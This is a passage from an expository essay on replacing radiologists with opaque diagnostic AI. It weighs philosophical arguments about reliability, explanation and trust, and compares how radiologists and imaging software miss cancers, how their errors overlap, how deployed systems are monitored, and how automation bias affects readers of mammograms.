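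The pigeon argument is weakest at step 4. We might reject the pigeon because it can fall ill or lose interest once it has eaten, and because the birds in the experiment differed widely in skill. Those reasons don't apply to the software, since a hospital can keep one version of a program unchanged and test it on a hundred thousand mammograms. Alvarado needs a reason that applies to both, such as their inability to explain what they detected in the image.

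Rejecting an accurate reader can also harm patients. Suppose 60 women in a group of 10,000 have breast cancer, and radiologists would find 50 of the cancers and the pigeons 54, with the same number of false alarms. A screening programme that rejects the pigeons would miss four more cancers. Anyone who defends step 3 has to explain what those four women get in return. Having a reader who can explain her diagnoses is a good answer only if the explanations help someone.

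### Tested drugs and tested software

Alex John London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. In 2019 he argued that critics of opaque AI hold it to a standard medicine doesn't meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Evidence that patients improved was enough to justify prescribing both drugs.

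Trusting a convincing explanation can even harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. By the time clinical trials showed that this theory was false, many women had undergone a mutilating operation.

London would therefore regulate software much as we regulate drugs, by letting hospitals use a program only for tasks on which tests had shown it to be accurate. His discussion of a well-known pneumonia model shows why the restriction matters. The model ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. But the model had been tested only on predicting who would die under normal care, so a hospital that used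 it to decide who could safely go home would have put asthma patients in danger.

The comparison with drugs has limits. A patient whose headache persists knows the aspirin failed, but a woman whose cancer the software missed feels fine, perhaps for a year or more. Aspirin is also the same everywhere, while a program's accuracy can vary because images differ between scanners and hospitals. These are reasons to test software more thoroughly than London's examples suggest, and to keep testing it after approval, but they don't show that its diagnoses must come with explanations.

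Alvarado has a different reason for rejecting the comparison between trust in AI and trust in pharmaceuticals. He says AI is a technology for expanding what we know. But a laboratory blood test also exists only to supply information, and most doctors who order one couldn't describe the chemistry. They rely on it because someone has checked its results. That seems reasonable, and it's unclear why they couldn't rely on an AI that reads mammograms for the same reason.

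### Can a reliable process justify belief?

London's position fits reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply a version they call computational reliabilism to medical AI.

They first argue that transparency can't do what its supporters hope. Suppose a program classifies a mole as a melanoma, and a second program produces a heat map of the areas that supposedly mattered. The second program is opaque too, so the doctor has no good reason to believe that the map shows what the first program did. To check the second program she would need a third, and so on.

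Durán and Jongsma would look at evidence from outside the program instead. They take four indicators of reliability from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek. Applied to mammography software, they would look something like this:

- Verification and validation: developers check the program's calculations against known solutions and its results against real cases, such as mammograms with biopsy results.
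- Robustness analysis: researchers find out whether the results survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different scanner.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful use: hospitals know where the program has worked and where it has failed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge whether the results make medical sense.

If the indicators are good, a doctor may believe the result without knowing how the program reached it. But the formal definition behind this claim is weak. It requires only that the next results are more likely to be trustworthy if the system is reliable than if an unreliable process got the earlier ones right by luck. A program that is right 70% of the time could meet that condition. The definition distinguishes a reliable program's record from a lucky one, but it doesn't specify how accurate a program must be before a hospital may stop having radiologists read mammograms.

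The fourth indicator, expert knowledge, also makes it hard to use the theory to defend replacement. Durán and Jongsma give it the most weight, partly because a system that is reliable at one hospital may be less so at another. Their example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments and was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. If a health service stopped training radiologists, it would eventually lose the people whose judgement helps to show that the software is reliable. Although they criticise transparency, Durán and Jongsma also suggest adding it as a further indicator and at one point call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the theory doesn't require it.

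Durán and Jongsma also deny that a justified belief is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a program correctly reports that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe. Another, also to be safe, waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The program's reliability doesn't determine which doctor is right. They conclude that people should stay involved in decisions and that replacing physicians altogether is undesirable.

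This is less of an obstacle to Katz's plan than it looks, because in breast screening people can make much of the value judgement in advance, when they decide how many healthy women the programme may recall for each cancer it finds. The software would then apply the same cut-off to everyone. Decisions on a preterm ward are harder to settle beforehand because they depend on each baby's condition and each family's wishes.

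### When the software and the doctor disagree

In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) imagine an oncologist who is right about 950 of 1,000 patients and a program that is right about 990. The oncologist says that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, but the program classifies her as ineligible. If only error counts matter, the program's answer is better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think reliabilism is incomplete because we also need to know what the errors are like.

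In an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a man called Roger sorts photographs of cubes from photographs of other things. He is nearly always right, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Most of us would then doubt whether Roger knew what a cube was, even if his score remained excellent. Image software can make mistakes of this kind. In one case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a neural network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

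Rathkopf and Heinrichs call a mistake a strange error if it results from a feature of the input that people can't notice or would consider irrelevant, and if it would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the truth. In their medical example, a program that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases labels a brain tumour as meningitis. They doubt that a yes-or-no diagnosis can be radically wrong, since there is only one wrong answer. On that view, screening software that only separates suspicious mammograms from normal ones would make few strange errors, if any. I would also count a case their definition misses, in which software clears a mammogram with a tumour that any radiologist would see at a glance.

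 Such a miss would count as one error like any other, but it would worry a hospital far more.

In the oncology example, the oncologist is wrong about 50 out of 1,000 patients and the program about 10. If they are never wrong about the same patient, they disagree about 60 patients, and the program is right about 50 of those, or 83%. If the oncologist is also wrong about all ten patients the program gets wrong, they disagree about 40, and the program is right every time. So an oncologist who knows only their error rates should follow the program. She might do better still if she could pick out the disagreements in which the program is wrong, but for that she has to know what kinds of mistakes it makes. Rathkopf and Heinrichs are right that error counts don't contain this information, but it doesn't follow that her own answer is better justified than the program's.

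If the oncologist follows the program, she can't give the patient a medical reason, and if she overrules it, she goes against its better record. In 2020 the philosopher Thomas Grote and the neuroscientist Philipp Berens argued that opaque advice can undermine clinicians' authority in this way, because they can't assess how reliable a particular diagnosis is. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that post hoc explanations, though they only approximate what a program does, can still make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Experiments can test whether they do.

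### Radiologists can't fully explain themselves either

A rule that doctors may only use a reader whose inner workings they understand would exclude radiologists. Popular Science's *Pigeons are surprisingly good at detecting cancer* describes a researcher, DiGirolamo, who plans to train AI on recordings of radiologists' eye movements and pupils. He wants to capture their responses to subtle abnormalities, including those in scans they go on to call normal. The plan assumes that radiologists' eyes can react to abnormalities they don't consciously notice. A radiologist who missed an abnormality this way couldn't tell a colleague why, because she wouldn't know that she had responded to it.

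Durán and Jongsma cite this kind of opacity as a reason not to demand more transparency from AI than from people. Alvarado objects that a practice can be common and still be wrong. Corruption is widespread, for example, and we still condemn it. In a note to his paper on trust, he lists their article among the work that overlooks this. He has a point, but the comparison doesn't quite fit. A government can try to abolish corruption, but a hospital can't stop reading scans until it finds a reader it fully understands. It has to choose among the readers available, and if they are all opaque, it can't choose on the basis of opacity alone.

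Unlike software that gives only a diagnosis, a radiologist can give reasons that someone else can check. If she says that a lump has an irregular edge and wasn't there three years ago, another radiologist can look at the edge and the old scan, and may disagree. This makes her explanation useful even if it isn't what actually led her to call the lump suspicious. Software that marks the lump on the image offers some of the same help, because a radiologist can look there too.

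This advantage mostly disappears when a mammogram is normal. A radiologist who finds nothing has nothing to point to, and "I looked and saw no cancer" is hardly more informative than a program's low suspicion score. Katz's plan would have software decide alone on these images.

Many people in radiology nevertheless expect more of software than of colleagues. At a hospital in Copenhagen, a local expert thought that a new program for grading knee osteoarthritis had graded its first patient wrongly. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports that the radiology department's staff, when surveyed afterwards, would accept an error rate of 6.8% for AI and 11.3% for humans. By that standard, the department would reject a program that was wrong 9% of the time and keep a doctor who was wrong 11%. A stricter limit for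 AI can make sense, because one faulty program may repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it, but the individual patient would be better off with the program.

### Trust or reliance?

Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. People rely on a lift to stop at the right floor and are annoyed if it doesn't, but they feel betrayed if a friend they trusted reveals a secret. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues on this basis that doctors and patients can rely on AI but can't trust it, and that its spread could affect the relationships of trust on which medical care depends. Rathkopf and Heinrichs similarly note that if you trust someone with your car, you presume that they want to take care of it as well as expecting that they will. Hardly anyone thinks that today's AI has motives of that kind.

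Other philosophers use "trust" more broadly. *Keep Trusting* points out that people commonly say they trust their bathroom scales and rely on their cardiologists. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes Philip Nickel's proposal that trusting a medical AI means giving it discretion to answer questions such as what disease a patient has. C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, like that of a climber who stops thinking about the rope. Rathkopf and Heinrichs agree that people could have this attitude to software, but think it would be dangerous for anyone responsible for deploying the software to adopt it. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) finds no widespread agreement in the policy world either on what "trustworthy AI" means, and attributes this to four different worldviews.

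Much of this disagreement is about the word "trust". Even if Hatherley is right that software is not the sort of thing one can trust, a hospital could still have excellent reasons to rely on it. A woman whose mammogram the software clears would then need to trust the people who chose the software, set its cut-off and monitor its results. Rathkopf and Heinrichs similarly recommend trusting the institutions that manage AI, not the technology. Many women already depend on a clinic to employ competent readers, because they never meet the radiologist who reads their screening mammogram.

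Di Nucci (2025), in *Trusting Experts?*, argues that experts have to be trustworthy but don't have to be trusted. A superb radiologist whose patients all doubted her would still be an expert. Similarly, how much people trust software doesn't show whether it is reliable. In *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, radiologists said that before trusting AI they would want scientific validation, assessment by an independent body and a chance to test it themselves on thousands of mammograms. Even then, they said, they would never trust it completely and would put their own opinion first. The three conditions are sensible, but radiologists who would always prefer their own opinion, whatever the tests showed, are no longer responding to evidence about the software.

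### What better testing could settle

Tests can answer several of the objections to relying on accuracy. The pigeons' failure with lumps became clear as soon as they saw new images, and software that has memorised its training cases would fail in the same way. Researchers can catch a program that relies on a misleading clue, the equivalent of snow, by testing it on images from other hospitals, where the clue is absent. They can also alter the images, as Levenson and colleagues did when they compressed the slides.

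Rare errors are harder to rule out. Suppose a hospital fears that software will sometimes clear a tumour that any radiologist would see. If this doesn't happen in *n* cancers, the true error rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of seeing no such errors, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is about 5%. To be 95% confident that the software clears fewer than one obvious tumour in every 1,000 cancers, researchers would need 3,000 cancers without such an error. At the rate found in PRAIM, 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women, that means screening about 526,000 women. They might have to start again after a substantial software update.

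The same arithmetic applies to any individual radiologist, who will never read 3,000 cancers under test conditions. But doctors have long experience of the mistakes people make, and one radiologist's odd habits don't spread to other hospitals. It therefore makes sense to demand more evidence for software that reads alone than for software whose readings a radiologist checks. A 2025 review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, similarly finds the arguments against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the arguments against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

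Alvarado argues that opaque systems wrong people by lowering their status as knowers, even when the answer is correct, so no amount of accuracy testing would resolve this worry. The University of Oregon article describes Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner with a consistently good record of rehabilitation who was refused parole after an algorithm rated his risk. Neither he nor his lawyers nor the parole board could see the variables behind the rating, so they couldn't challenge it. A radiologist who sees a tumour and can't get a hospital to reconsider the software's diagnosis would suffer a similar wrong, and her patient would suffer a worse one.

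A hospital can prevent this by letting any doctor or patient ask for a radiologist to read an image that the software has cleared. The hospital doesn't need to know how the software reached its result. This option would help less in breast screening, because a woman who feels well and has received a normal result has little reason to ask.

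## How do the errors of AI differ from those of radiologists?

A second reading by a radiologist protects a patient only if the radiologist notices what the software missed, which depends on the kinds of errors each makes. Radiologists often overlook findings because human attention is limited. Software fails mainly when an image is unlike those it was trained on or when it responds to something other than the disease. Both are likely to miss cancers that barely show on the image.

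### How radiologists miss findings

Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, and sorted the misses into three kinds. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the nodule. In a recognition error, her gaze comes within 2.8 degrees of it but stays for less than 600 milliseconds. In a decision error, she looks for longer but still doesn't report it, and Kundel and Nodine assumed that she noticed the nodule and misjudged it. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, about 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so in most cases the radiologist had looked at the nodule she missed.

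The shares of search, recognition and decision errors vary with the kind of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors were relatively rare in a study of CT lung screening. When radiologists viewed a virtual flight through the colon, they made almost no search errors, and most of their errors were failures to recognise what they had looked at.

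Finding one abnormality can also make a radiologist less likely to find the next. Researchers called this "satisfaction of search", a misleading name because it implies that radiologists stop looking after the first find. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* cites a study in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. Recognition errors were 20% more common when there were several targets.

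Radiologists can miss even large, obvious objects. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which researchers from Harvard's Visual Attention Lab asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for nodules in five chest CT scans. The last scan included an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes other experiments that used unexpected findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass. Software that detects only nodules would also have failed to report the gorilla, because it has no way to report anything else.

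Radiologists are more likely to miss cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with the added cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the same cancers on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

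The likely explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see. False alarms were less frequent in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), which fits this explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. The setting changed as well as the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect in a laboratory search for lesions, perhaps because the task was easy. If the effect is real, software has an advantage because its cut-off stays the same however rare cancer is.

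Fatigue, the human weakness that advocates of replacement mention most, has a fairly small measured effect. *Fatigue in radiology* describes an analysis of 2.9 million examinations that found more major discrepancies (disagreements between two readings that could affect the patient) on longer and busier shifts. Among residents working more than ten hours at a stretch, the rate was 2% in the last two hours and 1% earlier. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites rates of 0.14% overnight and 0.13% by day for X-rays, ultrasound and CT, a difference of one examination in 10,000. The gap was wider for MRI and CT of the blood vessels, at 0.23% and 0.15%.

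Rest may prevent some of these errors. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* comes from a hospital that limits shifts to 12 hours and gives radiologists a day off before night shifts. Senior colleagues there corrected no more reports at night than by day, though nights were also less busy.

### How often are radiologists wrong?

Radiologists' average error rate of 3 to 5%, which Knowable Magazine converts into about 40 million errors a year worldwide, applies to diagnostic images of all kinds, many of them normal. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* cites a much higher estimate of 33% for abnormal chest examinations. The two figures are compatible. If a tenth of examinations are abnormal, and radiologists get a third of those wrong but hardly any of the normal ones, their overall error rate is a little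 over 3%.

Many published figures measure disagreement, because researchers often have no biopsy or follow-up to show who was right. In 1959 Garland had an expert panel rate 5,000 chest X-rays. *Let us talk about mistakes* reports the results as discrepancies of 30% between readers and 21% when the same reader looked again.

More recent studies compare trainees' reports with those of consultants. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* found discrepancies in 14.5% of 993 CT and MRI examinations, and major ones in 1.8%. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* found discrepancies in 14% of 1,250 CT scans, and major ones in 6%. Neither study measures how often experienced radiologists are wrong, and the consultants may have been wrong in some of the disagreements. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* examined this problem by simulating radiologists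 with a known error rate of 17%, checked by reviewers who were wrong 13% or 22% of the time.

None of these percentages can be compared with a company's figure for its software. A fair comparison needs radiologists and the software to read the same images, with a reference standard that doesn't depend on either.

### What software detects instead of the disease

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by putting a drain into the chest. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) points out that popular collections of chest X-rays often include images taken after this treatment, with the drain in view. A model trained on them can score well by detecting drains, which researchers call shortcut learning. It may then miss the collapsed lung of someone who has just arrived in the emergency department, who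 has no drain yet and still needs the diagnosis.

The best-known demonstrations that models can rely on signs of where an image came from are several years old. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) studied models that looked for pneumonia. The researchers assembled sets of X-rays in which pneumonia was more common at one hospital system than at another, and varied the size of the difference. The larger the difference, the more the models relied on these signs and the worse they did on images from elsewhere. During the pandemic, DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 classifiers had learned traces of how different hospitals took their images, according to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026).

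Researchers can test whether a model uses a misleading pattern in its training images by changing the suspected cue and seeing whether the model's answer changes. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains that this gives stronger evidence than finding the pattern in the images. In *RoentMod* (2025), Cooke, Jung and colleagues did this with four chest X-ray models, including two foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They took X-rays with no reported abnormality and used an image generator to add one disease at a time. Adding a lung mass should hardly affect a model's score for a hernia, but in all four models, adding one disease changed the scores for all the others. Even in Ark+, the model least prone to this, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

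Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use the presence of almost any disease as a clue to the rest. However, the image generator often enlarged the heart when the researchers had asked for a different disease, so a higher score for an enlarged heart was sometimes correct. The generator may also have left traces that people can't see but the models could detect. All four models are publicly available, and commercial products may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that shortcuts remained a problem after the 2010s.

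### Weaknesses hidden by a good average

A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different from one another. Suppose software finds 95% of solid tumours and 75% of subsolid ones, which are fainter. If nine in ten tumours are solid, its overall sensitivity is 93%, and a reader who sees only that figure would not know that the software misses a quarter of subsolid tumours. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

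The Radiological Society of North America's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a more recent study that found a similar pattern in commercial mammography software. Sung Eun Song and colleagues ran the software on mammograms of 1,097 invasive cancers, and it missed 14% of them. It most often missed hormone-receptor-positive cancers, which make up about 70% of all breast cancers. It was also more likely to miss small tumours and those in dense breasts. Radiologists who reviewed the missed cancers judged 62% of them visible enough to act on. A hospital can look for subgroups in which the software does worse only if it has recorded the relevant details, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) gives missing records as one reason such subgroups remain hard to find.

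Software can lose even more accuracy on images from new sources than the 20 percentage points that Works in Progress reports. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) describes a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset. Public COVID-19 collections often took their infected and uninfected patients from different sources, so a model could score well by telling the sources apart.

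AI does not always perform worse on images from new sources. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* tested one commercial product on 275,900 mammograms from machines by four manufacturers. At the different sites, double reading with the software as one reader was at least as good as double reading by two humans. But the problem persists in newer models. Cooke and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from one collection. It beat the foundation models on images from that collection, but models trained on larger and more varied sets did better on images from elsewhere.

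Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients. Earlier chest X-ray classifiers systematically underdiagnosed Black patients, according to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. A basic prompt produced ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups, while a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced none.

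Black patients accounted for four of the ten instances in which one racial group had significantly lower accuracy. That is more than an even split among four groups would give, but ten is a small number, and the count doesn't show how large the differences were. The test measured whether the models named the right diagnosis in difficult cases, so it can't show whether screening software misses more cancers in some groups than in others.

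### Do radiologists and software miss the same cases?

In Langlotz's example of lung nodules, the program finds 95% and the radiologist 90%. To calculate the share that both miss, let *a* be the share that the AI misses, *h* the share that the radiologist misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. Then:

P(both miss) = *ah* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*) × *h*(1 − *h*))

Suppose the AI misses 5% of nodules (*a* = 0.05) and the radiologist misses 10% (*h* = 0.10). If their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), both miss the same 0.5% of nodules. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. If the radiologist misses everything the AI misses, both miss the same 5%. The correlation is then only 0.69, because she also misses some nodules that the AI finds.

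The pair reaches its best sensitivity only if the hospital acts on an alarm from either reader, which adds false positives. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that each reader alone would flag 5% of healthy patients and that their false alarms overlap as much as their misses do.

| Overlap of errors | Nodules both miss | Nodules the pair can find | Healthy patients flagged by at least one |
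|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 99.5% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 8.3% |
| Complete overlap | 5% | 95% | 5% |

So the difference between the readers helps them find more nodules, but it can also nearly double the false alarms. The formula applies when the two read the scan separately. If the radiologist sees the AI's answer first, she may repeat its mistakes, which would increase the overlap between their errors.

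The errors of AI and radiologists are unlikely to be completely independent, because some images are hard for any reader. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests of each, the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. The paper also cites *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that cancers that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

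In a study from Seoul, *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran commercial software on the mammograms of 454 women who had already had cancer in one breast and developed it in the other, and compared the results with the radiologists' original reports. Their data can be used to calculate how much the software's errors overlap with the radiologists'.

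| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 | 66 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 |

If the software and the radiologists had made independent errors, they would have missed about 85 of the same cancers. They missed 145, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. Doctors used other means, such as ultrasound or MRI, to find the cancers that radiologists had missed on the mammograms, and some of these may not have been visible on a mammogram. Both the software and the radiologists would miss any such cancer, which would raise the correlation without being evidence that they share a weakness.

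Even with this much overlap, the software and the radiologists together found 309 cancers, compared with 271 for the software alone and 243 for the radiologists alone. But combining them also added false alarms, because the software flagged 28 of 454 women without cancer, and radiologists had read 25 of those 28 mammograms as normal. Survivors have a yearly risk of 0.3 to 1% of cancer in the other breast, so perhaps five in 1,000 would develop one in a year. At the study's rates, acting on the software's alarms as well as the radiologists' would find 0.7 more cancers among those 1,000 women and cause about 55 more false alarms.

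Other studies found different amounts of overlap. In the Seoul study, radiologists missed 79% of the cancers that the software missed. Song told RSNA that the figure in her study was about a third. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, human readers had a median error rate of 62.6% on the 13 cancers that AI failed to locate. A hospital therefore can't assume that a correlation from someone else's study applies to its own patients.

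Studies have also compared the kinds of cancer that AI and radiologists miss. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. This fits the idea that people overlook large, visible things. But several people had read each mammogram, and a cancer counted as missed by humans if any one of them missed it, which makes the human readers look worse. In the Seoul study, cancers that only the radiologists found were more common in women who had kept the treated breast after surgery. Jung and colleagues suggest that radiologists may be better at recognising changes caused by an operation.

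Whether software assists radiologists or replaces them matters a great deal. An RSNA press release describes an algorithm that located nearly a third of the interval cancers in a set of three-dimensional mammograms, but only 84.4% of 334 cancers that screening had found. Suppose a programme finds 100 cancers and another 25 appear as interval cancers. With the algorithm added, radiologists could find up to eight of those 25 earlier. If the algorithm replaced the radiologists, it could find the same eight earlier but would miss about 16 of the 100.

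### One fault in many hospitals

Suppose a radiologist tends to overlook a kind of cancer that appears on one mammogram in 10,000. If she reads 5,000 mammograms a year, she will miss one such cancer every two years. If software with the same weakness reads two million mammograms a year across many hospitals, it will miss 200 a year.

The software doesn't necessarily miss more cancers overall. The 400 radiologists needed to read those two million mammograms would also have blind spots, and together they could miss more than 200 cancers. But their blind spots differ, so a second radiologist has a fair chance of catching what the first one overlooked. A second opinion from another hospital gives a woman little protection if that hospital uses the same software. The software also repeatedly misses cancers in the same kind of patient, so a small group can bear most of the harm.

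A second AI product may catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than a hospital expects. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether four general AI models and human judges could detect synthetic legal evidence in nearly a thousand images. The correlation in which images they got right was 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between the humans and any one model. Radiology software may behave differently, but the result gives hospitals a reason to measure how much two products' errors overlap before relying on one to check the other.

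Radiologists can share a weakness, as copies of the same software do. If people miss cancers because cancers are rare, the problem affects radiologists everywhere, and no hospital can avoid it by hiring someone else. A shared fault in software may be easier to fix, since the manufacturer can send one correction to every hospital, though a faulty update would spread just as quickly.

### What can monitoring detect?

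A hospital can notice some problems within days. If its software usually flags 8% of mammograms but flags 15% in the week after a new scanner arrives, something is probably wrong, and the hospital can investigate before biopsy results come back. Software can also compare incoming images with earlier ones and raise an alarm if they look unusual. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that such checks catch obvious outliers but struggle with subtle differences in how a machine takes the image, which can reduce accuracy without triggering an alarm.

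Missed cancers take longer to show up. At the rate in PRAIM, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year might see 57 cancers. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, its misses would rise from about six a year to 11. The clinic could probably notice that, but only after interval cancers appeared and the next round of screening took place. If sensitivity fell by the same amount only for a subgroup with a tenth of the cancers, the misses in that group would rise from about 0.6 to 1.1 a year, and a single clinic could not distinguish this from chance. Hospitals that use the same software could find such a fault sooner by pooling their results.

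Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals also monitor how often doctors and AI err on the same cases. Doctors would record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and the hospital would then count the cases that only the doctor, only the AI or both got wrong. They designed this for language models, but the same count works for image software. It could show, for instance, whether an update had made the software more accurate on average but worse at catching what radiologists miss. This again requires many cases. They suggest rejecting a system if it and doctors share more than 1.2 times as many errors as chance would produce, and an audit passes only if it has enough cases to rule that out. In their worked example, a doctor and an AI whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% with 20,000.

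Evans and colleagues suggest turning their experiment into a routine check by slipping mammograms with known results into radiologists' ordinary work. This would work less well for software. An unchanged program will usually give an old test image the same score, so the test would not reveal that a new scanner had made the program less accurate. To detect that, the hospital would need images taken on the new scanner, with known results.

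If software reads mammograms alone, the hospital could ask radiologists to check a random sample of those the software clears. Suppose the software wrongly clears 3 women in 10,000, the figure Lubarsky gave. A sample of 1,000 cleared mammograms would then have a 74% chance of containing no missed cancer. If the error rate doubled, the chance would still be 55%.

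## Do radiologists follow AI advice when it is wrong?

In experiments, radiologists often repeat the AI software's mistakes instead of catching them, including some on images they would probably have read correctly without help. This can happen both when the software marks something harmless and when it fails to mark a cancer.

### False alarms and missing marks

Suppose software marks a fold of normal tissue on a mammogram and the radiologist calls a healthy woman back for more tests. Psychologists call this a commission error, because the radiologist acted on wrong advice. In an omission error, the software fails to mark a cancer and the radiologist overlooks it too. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, who trace both errors to people using a machine's cues instead of looking carefully themselves.

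AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) instead classifies errors by outcome, so calling a normal mammogram malignant is a commission error and calling a cancer normal is an omission error. If software labels a cancer benign and the radiologist agrees, this definition counts an omission error because the cancer was missed, while the other counts a commission error because the radiologist followed wrong advice.

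Radiologists can usually catch the software's false alarms more easily than its misses, because they can look at the marked spot and decide that it is harmless. To catch a miss, they have to search the whole image as carefully as they would without the software, so it saves them little time.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier experiments and attributed both kinds of error to how people divide their attention. They found that complacency, or monitoring a machine too little, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who has seen a machine succeed hundreds of times will tend to give it less attention and the other tasks more, which does harm only when the machine fails.

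A radiologist reading a chest CT might search less thoroughly for nodules, which the software is designed to detect, and spend longer on the heart and bones, which it does not assess. This is a reasonable way to use limited time if the software finds nearly every nodule, but she is then likely to miss any nodules the software misses. When the software marks something harmless, she may also look straight at it without paying enough attention to the features that show it is harmless.

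In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use "automation bias" only for wrong advice and "complacency" for missing advice. They studied the first failure after a machine had repeatedly worked correctly, when people are presumably least prepared for one.

### Dratsch and colleagues' experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a sham AI system that they believed was real. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and could also display a heat map. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

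| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch says in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that he expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced readers but was surprised by their effect on the very experienced ones. The inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. According to AuntMinnie, they were also less confident in their own ratings than the other two groups.

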